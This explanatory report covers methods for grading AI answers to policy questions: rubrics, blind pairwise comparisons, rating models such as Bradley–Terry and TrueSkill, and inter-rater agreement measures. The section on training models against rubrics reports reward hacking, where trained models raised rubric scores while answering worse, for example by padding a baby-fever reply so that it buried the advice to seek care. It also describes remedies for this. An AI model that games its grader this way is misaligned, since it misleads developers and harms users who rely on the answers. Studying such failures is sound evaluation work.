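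They tested the idea by training small models on the resulting scores. For one of the models, the average result on three sets of questions was 66.4 with a plain sum and 72.6 with reduced credit. Removing the credit entirely gave 64.0, worse than the plain sum, probably because graders sometimes misjudge the earlier criterion. Writing the condition into the text of the later criterion and adding up as usual gave 69.9. That version is the easiest to adopt for people writing a rubric by hand.

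The method does not handle alternatives, such as "either an elasticity or values of time", so rubric authors still have to write those branches, and they will miss some. A rubric can let graders flag an answer that reaches the same goal by an unlisted route, and an expert can then decide whether to add a branch. If the expert adds one, graders should rescore every answer to that question to be fair to the other models.

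### Coverage, length and expert preference

In 2025, Sharma and colleagues used their rubrics to test three "deep research" systems, which search the web and write long reports. Google's system scored highest, with 67.7 per cent when partly met criteria earned half credit and 61.5 per cent when they earned none. OpenAI's scored 66.4 and 59.7 per cent, and Perplexity's 56.6 and 48.7 per cent.

Those systems are out of date, but their failures are still instructive. Between 45 and 50 per cent of the failures involved points the question left unstated or combining evidence from several sources. Communication quality accounted for less than 20 per cent. Someone who enjoyed the prose could easily have missed this when giving an overall rating. Most of the failures on unstated points involved criteria that the authors had marked as optional. A planner who asks for a toll forecast may never mention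 the trains, yet who loses from the toll can depend on them, so rubric authors should not treat a point as optional just because the question leaves it out.

Yifei, Chang and colleagues (2025) built rubrics on a much larger scale for *ResearchQA*. They had a language model extract 21,400 questions and 160,000 criteria from published survey articles in 75 fields, on the principle that experts had already decided what was important when they wrote the surveys. Thirty-one annotators, almost all doctoral students, considered 87 per cent of the criteria they checked worth at least a sentence in an answer. Economics has only 55 questions and one annotator.

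The rubrics brought automated grading slightly closer to expert opinion. When a language model chose the better of two answers, it agreed with the experts 71 per cent of the time. When the researchers combined its choice with rubric scores, agreement rose to 74 per cent. The experts agreed with one another 84 per cent of the time, so the rubrics closed about a quarter of the gap. The gain is useful, but it does not show whether the experts preferred the answers with the better method.

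The best of 18 systems, from Perplexity, covered 75 per cent of the rubric content. It did not fully cover 89 per cent of the criteria for a particular citation or 52 per cent of those for limitations or comparisons. Criteria for limitations made up less than 3 per cent of the total, so an answer could miss them all and its score would drop very little. A policy rubric with many criteria for background facts and one for crowding would have the same weakness.

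Coverage also rises with length. Yifei and colleagues normally asked for 250 words. When they removed that limit, the best system's average answer grew from 267 to 1,431 words and its coverage rose from 76 to 85 per cent. Some of the extra text was presumably useful analysis. Length alone did not ensure high coverage, since another system averaged 789 words and covered only 59 per cent. But if a rubric has no deductions, an irrelevant paragraph never lowers the score and sometimes raises it.

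Sharma and colleagues found a weaker link, with correlations of 0.24 to 0.28 between length and score for two of their three systems. They could not tell whether graders favoured length or longer reports met more of the rubrics' criteria. Separating the two would require varying the length while keeping the information the same. Until then, organisers can give every model the same word limit and deduct points for material that does not help answer the question. The "uses" wording also helps, because a long list of possible effects earns no points unless the answer calculates some of them.

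### Rubrics written by language models

Many researchers ask a language model to write rubrics because expert rubrics take so long to write. Zhang and colleagues tested how well this works on 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had chosen the better one. They selected difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was much longer, better formatted or more confident. Each automated grader chose between the answers under three conditions: with no rubric, with a rubric it wrote itself, and with a rubric written by people.

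| Automated grader | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human-written rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent. The models' own rubrics helped a little in most cases, but human-written ones added another 22 to 28 points. The graders could therefore apply good criteria they had not come up with themselves. Generating more rubrics did not close the gap. Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57 per cent however many it generated, but reached 75 per cent with just two criteria from the human rubric.

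The model-written rubrics contained many criteria but often the wrong ones. Across five generation methods, they included 26 to 54 per cent of the human criteria, and more than half of their own criteria matched none of the human ones. The graders in the study are older than the leading models of late 2026, which may write better rubrics, so the exact figures are probably out of date.

One of the failures resembles a policy-modelling problem. A user asked what savings 120,000 would produce over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human rubric favoured an answer that asked for the rate. The model-written rubric favoured an answer that assumed 3 per cent and calculated a total, because it checked the arithmetic but not the missing interest rate.

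The human-written rubric would not suit every policy question. It penalised any calculation that used a guessed rate, but forecasters often have to assume an elasticity, and a planner learns very little from an answer that only asks for more data. A better criterion for the toll question would require the answer to state the assumed value and show how the result changes under a different value.

Using a model to improve human-written criteria can also make them worse. When Sharma and colleagues had a model expand and rephrase their rubrics, agreement between automated graders and human experts dropped by about 15 to 20 percentage points. Adding a few short examples to the original criteria raised agreement by about 1 to 4 points. A criterion such as "Tests sensitivity, e.g. a higher value of time or fewer trains" is therefore probably more useful than a paragraph on the nature of uncertainty.

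A model can still help by suggesting omissions after the authors have finished their own list. They could then solve the toll problem with and without each suggestion and keep only those that change the result.

### Training models against rubrics

Developers also use rubrics to train models. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, an automated grader scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to favour the kinds of answers that scored best. Over thousands of rounds, the model can learn to satisfy the rubric without giving better advice, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

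Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small model on medical questions using a fairly reliable grader. Three leading models then compared its answers with the original model's. They preferred the trained model's answers on 86 per cent of the questions when they had the rubric, but the original model's on 78 per cent when they did not. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored 1.1 points higher for completeness, but 0.9 points lower for accuracy and 2.9 points lower for conciseness.

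*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar reversal. Training raised a small model's score on the usual HealthBench criteria from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given only the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that an answer should not bury the advice to seek medical care.

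The two papers explain this differently. Mahmoud and colleagues blame what rubrics leave out, such as penalties for errors and padding. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to adding up points, which lets a model make up for a missed decision with easy points elsewhere. To test this, its researchers kept every criterion word for word but gave credit only for complete groups of criteria. The score on the physicians' criteria recovered from 26.0 to 34.9, about a third of the loss, while making the answers 42 per cent shorter recovered almost nothing. Adding up points therefore matters, but omissions from the rubrics could help explain the remaining two-thirds of the loss.

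The damage also varied by subject. Under the ordinary weighted sum, the equivalent score fell by 29 points in medicine, 11 in science and 7 in dialogue, but rose by 16 in writing. None of the subjects was policy modelling, but a toll rubric that rewards mentions would probably be as easy to exploit as the medical ones, since a model can learn to name crowded trains far more easily than to calculate their effect.

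Researchers have proposed several remedies. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria during training in response to the model's errors, and *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair a rubric's defects before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the rubric keeps changing. It also describes a warning sign. Developers score the same answers with the training grader and with a stronger grader from another model family, and a growing gap between the scores suggests that the model is learning to score well with the training grader in particular.

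Organisers of a policy test cannot control how developers train their models, but they can publish a few rubrics as examples and keep the rest private. It also helps to change the facts of an invented case. If the trains in a private version have plenty of spare capacity, a model that routinely adds a crowding effect will get the rail journey time wrong.

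## Blind comparison of answers

In a blind comparison, a rater reads two or more answers to the same question, without knowing which model or person wrote each one, and chooses the best. Unlike a rubric, which rewards only what its writers thought to list, this method doesn't need a list of criteria. Choosing between two toll memos is also easier than deciding whether one of them deserves 3 or 4 out of 5, and a strict rater and a generous one can still pick the same winner. However, a vote records only a preference, so a rater who never noticed the crowded trains counts as much as one who did.

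### Setting up the comparison

The organisers first remove anything that could identify an answer's author, including a model's references to itself, file names and a closing offer of further help. They then put every answer into one template with the same headings and table style, because regular users can recognise some models by their bold type and bullet points. Specifying the length in the original prompt is safer than shortening answers afterwards, because a cut might remove an assumption that a rater should be looking for.

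*The role of large language models in the writing of surgical reviews* shows the procedure on a small scale. Ten AI tools and four trainee surgeons received the same prompt and a limit of three pages or 1,500 words. The researchers saved each text as a PDF with a random number, and three experienced surgeons marked them. The markers did not know how many texts came from AI, so they could not identify the last few by elimination. Some clues probably remained, because none of the trainees was a native English speaker and a uniform file format does not hide that.

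Some raters favour whichever answer they read first, so the order also matters. An automated grader can judge each pair twice, once in each order, and the organisers can record a tie if its choice changes. Human raters would remember their first verdict, so it is better to randomise the order for them, with each model's answers coming first about half the time.

Raters should be free to declare a tie, or they will have to separate two equally good memos by some trivial difference. Organisers commonly count a tie as half a win for each side, so a model with 40 wins, 30 losses and 30 ties has a win rate of 55 per cent. Publishing the number of ties helps, because 55 wins and 45 losses give the same figure. Raters could also have the option to answer "neither is usable", which would show a planner when the better of two memos still leaves out the free bridge.

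After voting, raters guess who wrote each answer. If they compare one human memo with one AI memo, random guesses will be right half the time on average, and 100 independent random guesses should include between 40 and 60 correct ones about 95 per cent of the time. A score of 75 would show that raters could often identify the source, but not that knowing it changed their votes. They may have decided which memo was worse and then assumed that a machine wrote it, so raters should also say what they based their guesses on.

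### What hiding the author removes

Blinding removes the effects of reputation and expectation, which also affect automated graders. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and Maes (2025) found in *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* that a language model grading economics papers favoured well-known authors and prominent institutions.

To measure how much a label matters, researchers can vary it separately from the text. Keenan, Karachiwalla and colleagues (2026), in *Man vs. machine*, did this with blog posts that summarised research on food systems. Their 366 respondents, in 11 countries, each read a post by a researcher or by ChatGPT-4. The experiment also randomised what they were told about its author, which was false for some of them. The posts had a standard format, and the AI versions were within 60 words of the human ones. The analysis estimated

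rating = base + a × (AI wrote it) + b × (reader told that AI wrote it) + c × (both)

Here a is the effect of the AI text when readers believe a person wrote it, b is the effect of an AI label on a human text, and c is the extra effect of a truthful AI label.

Human posts labelled as human received the highest ratings, and AI posts labelled as human received the lowest, about 5 to 6 per cent lower. Labelling the AI posts truthfully roughly closed this gap. Both results are significant only at the 10 per cent level. Labelling human posts as AI made no significant difference on average, but people who had never used AI rated such posts about half a point lower on a scale from 0 to 4. Label bias may therefore depend on who is on the panel.

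The label in this study also included a statement that researchers had reviewed the text and took responsibility for it, which is more reassuring than "an AI wrote this". Every respondent was told something about the author. Measuring how blinding itself affects the ratings would have required a third group that was given no information.

Government briefing notes are closer to a toll memo. Safaei and Longo (2024), in *The End of the Policy Analyst?*, prepared notes written by a language tool, by people, and by the tool with human editing. Two panels of retired senior public servants judged them, and only one panel knew that AI was involved. The tool's unedited notes were not useful, though the judges thought such notes might help a human analyst. The tools are long out of date, but organisers can still copy the design. They should recruit enough judges and assign them to the panels at random,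 because otherwise a few harsh judges on one panel could be mistaken for an effect of knowing about the AI.

Blinding doesn't change the writing, so raters can still mistake fluency for sound analysis. Keenan and colleagues found no sign that their readers rewarded easier prose. The AI posts were simpler, at a US school grade level of 14.6 against 16.9, but scored no higher. Over 80 per cent of the respondents had at least a master's degree, and they may have wanted more technical detail, so other panels may react differently.

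OpenAI's GDPval (2025) applied blind comparison to work from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals compared AI-made documents, spreadsheets and slides with a human expert's work on the same task, and judged the AI's work better, as good or worse. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, won or tied 47.6 per cent of the comparisons. OpenAI noted that Claude was particularly good at presentation, such as slide layout, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy. Each vote combined presentation and accuracy, so a city that cared mainly about accuracy might have chosen GPT-5.

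### From votes to strengths

With more than two models, raters seldom compare every pair equally often, and a model that has met weak opponents will have a flattering win rate. The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this by giving each model a strength, s. The log-odds of a win equal the difference between two strengths:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = s(A) − s(B)

where P is the probability that A beats B. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source code behind a public leaderboard where people vote between models' answers, uses this model.

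Suppose A's memos beat B's in 70 of 100 comparisons. The gap in strength is ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85. Its standard error is

1 / √(100 × 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.22

so a 95 per cent interval for the gap runs from 0.42 to 1.27, equivalent to a win rate of 60 to 78 per cent. If B in turn beats a third model, C, 60 per cent of the time, that gap is 0.41. The strengths then imply that A would beat C 78 per cent of the time, even if no rater has compared them.

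Predicting votes from a single strength score for each model assumes that all the models can be ranked on one scale, which can fail on policy questions. Raters might prefer model A to B for its revenue forecast, B to C for its results by income group, and C to A because its answers are easier to read. No set of scores can reproduce that cycle, so organisers should compare the predicted votes with the actual votes for each pair of models.

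The same equation can include length:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = s(A) − s(B) + b × (length of A's answer − length of B's answer)

with length in standard deviations. If A's answers are one standard deviation longer and b is 0.6, the adjusted gap is 0.85 − 0.6 = 0.25, and the win rate at equal length is 56 per cent. Even if b were known exactly, the interval would now run from 45 to 66 per cent, so A's lead could be chance. In practice the votes also have to supply b, which adds uncertainty. They can do so only if the difference in length varies. If A always wrote exactly 300 words more than B, no calculation could separate the effect of length from the quality of A's analysis. Arena-Rank's examples include a style-controlled leaderboard based on an extended version of the model.

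An adjustment like this can also remove credit for real quality. A memo that calculates how crowding slows the trains needs an extra paragraph, and raters may prefer it because of that calculation. The formula would attribute part of their preference to length and subtract it. To isolate the effect of length, researchers could add sentences with no new content to a random half of the memos and measure how many more votes those memos win. A word limit can also penalise a method that takes longer to explain.

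### One hundred votes on ten questions

The interval of 60 to 78 per cent assumes 100 independent votes. Suppose instead that ten raters each voted on the same ten questions. If A omitted the trains from one memo, all ten raters saw the omission, and their votes on that question will tend to agree.

In the extreme case, all ten raters agree on every question, and A wins seven questions and loses three. A gets 70 of the 100 votes, but they provide no more evidence than the seven-to-three result. If the two models were equally good, A would win at least seven of the ten questions about 17 per cent of the time.

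Real votes usually fall between these extremes. With a correlation of 0.3 between votes on the same question, the formula for the effective number of questions, applied to votes, gives

100 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 27

and the interval for the win rate widens to 51 to 84 per cent. Votes by the same rater can also be correlated, for instance if one of the ten always prefers tables.

A common way to estimate how much the win rate depends on the choice of questions is to resample whole questions. A computer draws ten questions at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, recalculates the win rate from all the votes on them, and does this thousands of times. The spread of these win rates is the estimate. With only ten questions it is still rough, and writing more questions would improve it much more than recruiting more raters.

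### The Zurich tournament

The largest use of blind comparison on policy research is the Autonomous Policy Evaluation project, or APE, at the University of Zurich's Social Catalyst Lab. Its AI agents choose a policy, find public data, estimate the policy's effect and write a full paper. The papers then compete with each other and with articles from two leading journals, the *American Economic Review* and the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*.

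Big Muddy Blog reported early in 2026 that Social Catalyst Lab's *Project APE* has a language model compare two papers without telling it which is AI-generated. The model judges each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. According to the project, Claude Code runs the research, so the lab chose a judge from another company, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, to avoid a model favouring work from its own family. A paper that fails checks for fabricated data or replication receives "virtual losses". The ratings therefore reflect some errors that a judge could not detect by reading, as well as the judge's preferences.

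Zampa (2026), in *Following the Crowd*, collected the standings on 13 April 2026, for 981 AI papers and 41 published ones. The published papers had an average Elo rating of 1743, and the AI papers 1263. Elo ratings, best known from chess, are Bradley–Terry strengths on a different scale:

log-odds of a win = Elo gap × ln(10) / 400

A gap of 480 points gives log-odds of 2.76, or a 94 per cent chance that an average published paper beats an average AI one. In the same month, published papers won a lower share of their matches, 82.9 per cent. The figures can differ because some AI papers are much better than average and some published ones are worse. In February the project's website had listed the AI papers' win rate against human ones as only 3.5 per cent. The AI papers had probably improved since then, but the judge had also changed from an earlier Gemini model, so the trend is uncertain.

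The official ranking uses TrueSkill, a system that Microsoft developed. It gives each paper an estimated quality, μ, and an uncertainty, σ, and updates both after every match. APE then ranks papers by a cautious score:

score = μ − 3σ

A paper with μ = 30 and σ = 2 scores 24. One with μ = 32 and σ = 4 scores 20 and ranks lower, although it is more likely to win a match between the two. In TrueSkill's standard settings, a new entry starts with μ = 25 and σ = 8.33, so its score is zero. The rule stops a paper from reaching the top after a few lucky wins, but it also ranks good new papers low until they have been in enough matches. On this measure, published papers averaged 27.8 and AI papers 12.3.

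How blind the judge really is remains doubtful. About 74 per cent of the AI papers use difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change over time in places with a policy and places without it. Only 24 per cent of the published papers do. Suppose the judge sees one paper of each kind and only one of them uses this method. If papers meet at random, the chance that it is the AI paper is

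(0.74 × 0.76) / (0.74 × 0.76 + 0.26 × 0.24) = 0.90

so the choice of method can reveal the source nine times out of ten. The judge may also have seen drafts of the published papers during its training. Organisers cannot remove the method from a paper, but they could ask the judge to guess the source after each match.

Zampa investigated whether AI papers do better on familiar topics. A program turned the abstract of each APE paper, and about 1.67 million economics abstracts, into vectors that lie close together when the topics are similar. The familiarity of a paper depends on its 100 nearest neighbours:

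familiarity = average of exp((similarity − 1) / τ)

where τ sets how quickly a neighbour's influence fades. With τ at 0.1, a neighbour with a similarity of 0.9 contributes 0.37 and one at 0.7 contributes 0.05. Zampa also allowed for the number of matches each paper had played and the share of them against AI papers, because a paper can earn a better score by meeting weaker opponents.

AI papers on familiar topics scored higher, but published papers showed no such pattern. This may be because the agents do better work where they have many examples to follow, or because the judge prefers familiar topics. Zampa favours the first explanation, because a biased judge should also have favoured published papers on familiar topics, but calls the evidence only suggestive. With just 41 published papers, a real pattern among them could easily go unnoticed. On a question about a toll, a blind automated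 judge might therefore still prefer a standard elasticity forecast to a better but less common method.

### Splitting the gap into ideas and execution

A tournament win does not show what was better about the winning paper. In *The Ideation Bottleneck*, Li (2026) tried to find out by scoring ideas separately from execution in 912 of APE's AI papers and 41 of the published papers.

A language model summarised each paper's abstract and introduction in 120 to 150 words, covering the problem, the gap in knowledge, the question, the method and the contribution, with instructions not to improve on the original. This removed the results and most of the style as well as the author's name. Two small models, which Li and two colleagues had trained on past publication decisions for an earlier study, then judged each idea by estimating the probability that it was exceptional. The average estimate was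 47.1 per cent for published papers and 16.5 per cent for AI papers.

To score execution, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite read each full paper separately and rated it from 1 to 5 on six criteria. The standard for identification strategy (the plan for separating the policy's effect from other causes) depended on the paper's method. The published papers averaged 4.38 and the AI papers 3.84. In the table, d is Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups. The last column shows each criterion's share of the overall gap after weighting.

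| Criterion | Weight | AI papers | Published papers | d | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification strategy | 25% | 3.69 | 4.41 | 0.81 | 33% |
| Econometric methods | 20% | 3.71 | 4.24 | 0.74 | 20% |
| Robustness and sensitivity | 20% | 3.91 | 3.98 | 0.08 | 3% |
| Data quality | 15% | 4.03 | 4.85 | 1.05 | 23% |
| Mechanism and external validity | 10% | 3.32 | 4.20 | 1.43 | 16% |
| Writing and presentation | 10% | 4.58 | 4.88 | 0.55 | 6% |

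The answers differ most, in d, on mechanisms, meaning why an effect occurs and where else it would hold. This criterion accounts for about a sixth of the gap because its weight is only 10 per cent. A rubric for toll forecasts should probably give it more weight, since a planner has to know how drivers and passengers will respond to a price that nobody has charged yet.

The two groups were practically equal on robustness. AI systems are good at repeating a calculation with different settings, but such checks can miss a factor that the calculation leaves out. An analyst could rerun version (c) of the invented toll with a dozen different values of time and never find out that the trains fill up, because none of the runs limits train capacity.

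Li attributes 71 per cent of the quality gap to ideas and 29 per cent to execution. These shares come from the two effect sizes:

2.23 / (2.23 + 0.90) = 0.71

A paper's tournament rank correlated more strongly with its execution score (0.40) than with its idea score (0.22), so the judge's choices had more to do with execution. The 71 per cent figure therefore does not mean that ideas decided that share of the matches. Only 7 of the 912 AI papers beat the median published paper on both scores, and 76 beat the bottom quarter on both.

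Part of the difference in ideas comes from how the study measured them. The training labels reflected the prestige of each paper's journal, and prestigious journals had already accepted all 41 human papers. One of the two models also rated generously, putting about 30 of the 41 in the top tier. The scale's definitions reserve that tier for journals such as the *American Economic Review*, which supplied 9 of the human papers. Both models had also learned mainly from decisions in management research.

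The execution scores depend on a single small model. Li used the same Gemini model as the tournament to keep the results consistent with it, so the study can't serve as an independent check on the tournament. If Gemini overrates large administrative datasets, for example, that bias will raise both the published papers' win rate and their data scores. Li acknowledges that human referees might have scored the papers differently. File format may also have affected the scores, because the AI papers came as typesetting source code and the published ones as PDFs that Li converted to plain text. A sounder test would convert all the papers to one format, then have human economists and a model from another company score a random sample.

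### Comparisons on the same question

In the Zurich tournament, each paper addresses its own question, so a good choice of topic can win a match. Serafin Grundl, a Federal Reserve economist, instead gave AI systems and 146 human research teams the same question and data. RM Compare's *When AI Beats Economists* (2026) explains that they had to estimate how eligibility for DACA, a US immigration programme, affected full-time employment. They did this three times, with less freedom each time. In the first task they designed the study themselves, in the second they followed a set design, and in the third they also received a cleaned dataset.

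Three language models read the code and reports and ranked submissions in groups of four, each with three from AI systems and one from people. All three models produced the same ranking, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists*. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 came first, Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex second, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 third, and the human teams last.

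Two of the reviewers, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, judged submissions from their own models. Self-preference does not explain the ranking, because Opus 4.6 also put its own model's submissions third, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no submissions, ranked the four in the same order. A preference common to all language models could still explain part of it. The reviewers could not check the estimates against a true effect, and the typical human and AI estimates were similar, although the human ones included more extreme values.

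Each ranking of four contains six pairwise results, so one reviewer's 300 groups yield 1,800. As with the toll votes, these provide less evidence than 1,800 independent results would, because three of the six pairs in each group involve the same human submission, which can lose all three if it is weak.

Human work beat AI in the Zurich comparison but lost in Grundl's. The difference fits Li's view that AI papers are weakest in their ideas, because Grundl's participants did not have to find a question. The human work also differed, since Zurich used published articles from leading journals, while Grundl used research teams' work that no editor had selected. A city that asks several models about the same toll also supplies the question, so Grundl's kind of comparison is more relevant for choosing between them.

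The choice of judge can reverse the result. *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?* (Havranek and Irsova, 2026) compares three AI reports on each of 44 economics meta-analyses, which are studies that combine the results of earlier research. The researchers who wrote each meta-analysis ranked the reports on it by usefulness. One report came from a single pass by a leading model, and the other two came from systems that Havranek and Irsova had built, in which several AI agents debate the paper. All three reports had the same template and length, and the researchers did not know which was which.

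Havranek and Irsova expected their own debate systems to win, but the authors who ranked the reports preferred the single pass. On average, it ranked 0.66 places above one debate system (95 per cent interval 0.32 to 1.00) and 0.57 places above the other (0.16 to 0.95). Since the three ranks add up to six, the average ranks were about 1.6 for the single pass and 2.2 and 2.3 for the debate systems. The second-placed system processed roughly thirty times as much text as the single pass. The finding is more credible because Havranek and Irsova hoped for the opposite result, masked the reports and registered their plan in advance.

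When Gemini ranked the same reports instead of the authors, it put one of the debate systems first. The reports shared a length and template, so length or layout probably did not cause the reversal. In a separate exercise, three AI judges almost always put the real journal referee's report last, while authors who remembered that report usually put it first. That comparison was not blind, because the authors knew where the report came from and may have associated it with getting published.

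The authors know their own papers better than any outside judge, but they ranked how useful the reports seemed for work they had already finished. The planner who asked for a toll forecast is the equivalent judge. Planners can say which memo would help most with the decision, but may need a modeller to notice that the memo they prefer assumes the trains never fill up.

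## Checking whether raters agree

A planner and a modeller may give the same toll memo very different scores, and averaging their scores hides the disagreement. Inter-rater agreement measures how consistently independent raters score the same answers, usually corrected for the agreement expected by chance. Organisers measure it because a ranking of models means little if it depends on who scored the answers.

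### Correcting for chance

Suppose two experts each read 100 answers about tolls, decide whether each one handles heterogeneity, and reach the same verdict on 90. That sounds reassuring, but two people who say "no" to nearly everything will agree most of the time even if they read carelessly. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

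Chance agreement is how often the experts would agree if each kept the same number of yeses and noes but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Two cases with the same raw agreement can have very different kappas.

| | Few answers handle heterogeneity | Half of them do |
|---|---|---|
| Both experts say yes | 5 | 45 |
| Both say no | 85 | 45 |
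| Only the first says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement | 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82 | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44 | 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80 |

In the first case each expert credits ten answers, but only five of those answers are the same. Anyone using the results to find models that handle heterogeneity would rely on verdicts that a second expert confirms half the time.

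In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians judged short answers to 200 medical questions. They agreed on 89.1 per cent of verdicts about Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, and on 82.9 per cent for the larger Gemma 3 27B. But kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was lower for the small model (0.62) than for the larger one (0.66). Only about 14 per cent of the small model's answers were right, so raters would often have agreed on "incorrect" by chance. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a similar gap for automated graders, with 85 per cent raw agreement on one popular benchmark corresponding to a kappa of about 0.48.

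Kappa can also be too harsh. If one expert prefers the plain memo in all 50 pairs and the other prefers it in 49, they agree on 98 per cent, but chance agreement is also 98 per cent and kappa is zero. This is a problem for tests where the right verdict is nearly always the same by design. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), which tests whether graders prefer polish to substance, therefore reports two alternatives. One is prevalence-adjusted, bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, which for yes-or-no verdicts is

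PABAK = 2 × observed agreement − 1

The other, Gwet's AC1, uses the kappa formula but calculates chance agreement as 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the average share of yes ratings.

Neither PABAK nor AC1 fully replaces kappa. PABAK is 0.80 in both toll cases, so it does not distinguish them. AC1 is higher in the first case (0.88) than in the second (0.80), even though the experts in the first case agreed on only half of the credited answers. When verdicts are lopsided, organisers should publish the four counts alongside whichever measure they choose.

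### Choosing a measure

| Scores | Raters | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, or unordered categories | The same two for every answer | Cohen's kappa |
| Ordered points, such as 0 to 4 | The same two for every answer | Weighted kappa |
| Categories | A fixed number per answer, but different people | Fleiss' kappa |
| Any type, with gaps in the data | Any number | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Numerical scores | Two or more | Intraclass correlation |

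Weighted kappa counts a large disagreement as worse than a small one. In its most common form,

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference / average squared difference expected by chance)

Suppose two experts use each score from 0 to 4 equally often and give 60 of 100 memos the same score. Ordinary kappa is 0.50, however far apart their scores are on the other 40. Quadratically weighted kappa is 1 − 0.4/4 = 0.90 if they differ by one point on each of those 40 memos, and 1 − 1.6/4 = 0.60 if they differ by two.

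Krippendorff's alpha has the same structure. As Krippendorff (2011) explains in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, it is

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Krippendorff's alpha works for categories, ordered points and numbers because the analyst chooses how to measure disagreement. It also handles missing scores and varying numbers of raters, which is why *Rating Roulette* (2025) prefers it to Cohen's and Fleiss' kappa. This is useful for a panel of busy experts who won't all score every memo.

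Intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers:

ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance between raters + remaining variance)

Another version of the intraclass correlation leaves out the variance between raters. If one expert gives four memos 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another gives them 0, 1, 2 and 3, this version is 1, even though the experts never give a memo the same score. The version that includes the variance between raters is 0.77. Stemler (2004), in *A Comparison of Consensus, Consistency, and Measurement Approaches to Estimating Interrater Reliability*, warns that treating all of these measures as a single concept called reliability is imprecise and may mislead. A city that only wants to rank models can use either expert's scores, but a city with a pass mark of 2 has to know which expert did the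 marking.

Averaging several ratings improves reliability. If a single rating has an ICC of r,

ICC of an average of k ratings = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

*How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) reports an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.49 to 0.55 for single human ratings, which implies 0.74 to 0.78 for the average of three. Organisers should therefore state whether the ICC they report is for single ratings or for an average. Even the higher figures may overstate agreement in this study, because it rotated its raters but used a version of ICC that assumes the same people score everything.

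Many researchers translate kappa values into words, using a scale from 1977 on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". The labels don't adjust for how common each verdict is or how many points the rating scale has. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026), two annotators judged the same model outputs, and kappa was 0.68 ("substantial") on a yes-or-no scale and 0.54 ("moderate") on a five-level one. The labels also imply more precision than a small sample can give. In the first toll case, with ten split verdicts as before, kappa would be 0.32 if the experts had jointly credited three answers and 0.53 if they had credited seven.

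### Training raters and settling disputes

Raters should practise on sample answers that don't count towards the results. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) uses scores that trained student assistants gave to university students' answers on economics. The assistants first heard an explanation of the tasks and criteria, then did a trial rating and discussed where they differed. For the invented toll, versions (a) to (d) would make good practice material because the organisers know exactly what each one leaves out.

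The raters then score alone, and the organisers calculate agreement from those first scores. Discussion can lead any two people to agree, sometimes only because one of them is more senior, so agreement measured afterwards is a poor test of the criteria.

It also helps to let raters abstain when they lack the expertise to judge an answer, as Philipp and colleagues told their physicians to do. The median abstention rate was 2.7 per cent on the easiest questions and 13.7 per cent on the hardest. A planner who cannot assess an elasticity formula should be able to abstain too. Organisers should publish the abstention rate, since agreement figures usually leave out the answers on which raters abstained.

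A third rater can settle disputes with a deciding vote. In the larger part of the medical study, which covered 3,600 questions, two physicians judged each answer, and a tenth panel member voted when they did not produce a majority. This settled 2,537 of 2,770 answers. The success rate is less impressive than it sounds, because a third vote always breaks a tie when there are only two possible verdicts.

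Discussion takes longer but shows why the raters differed. An expert who overlooked a sentence about train times can correct the score. If the experts read the criterion differently, the organisers should rewrite it, have every answer rescored, and measure agreement again on answers that nobody has discussed. They should also keep the original scores so that readers can see how much the discussion changed them.

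Evaluators should publish rater agreement for each criterion. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* points out that raters can mostly tell without subject knowledge whether an answer reaches a clear conclusion, but they need that knowledge to judge whether its economic argumentation is coherent. In an overall figure, close agreement on the first criterion could hide poor agreement on the second, which matters more in a policy test.

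### Strict and lenient raters

Suppose model A's memos deserve an average of 3.2 out of 4 and model B's deserve 2.8. A strict expert takes half a point off every score and a lenient one adds half a point. If the strict expert marks all of A's memos and the lenient one marks all of B's, A will average 2.7 and B will average 3.3, so the worse model will rank higher. Marking more memos in the same way would only make the organisers more confident in the wrong result.

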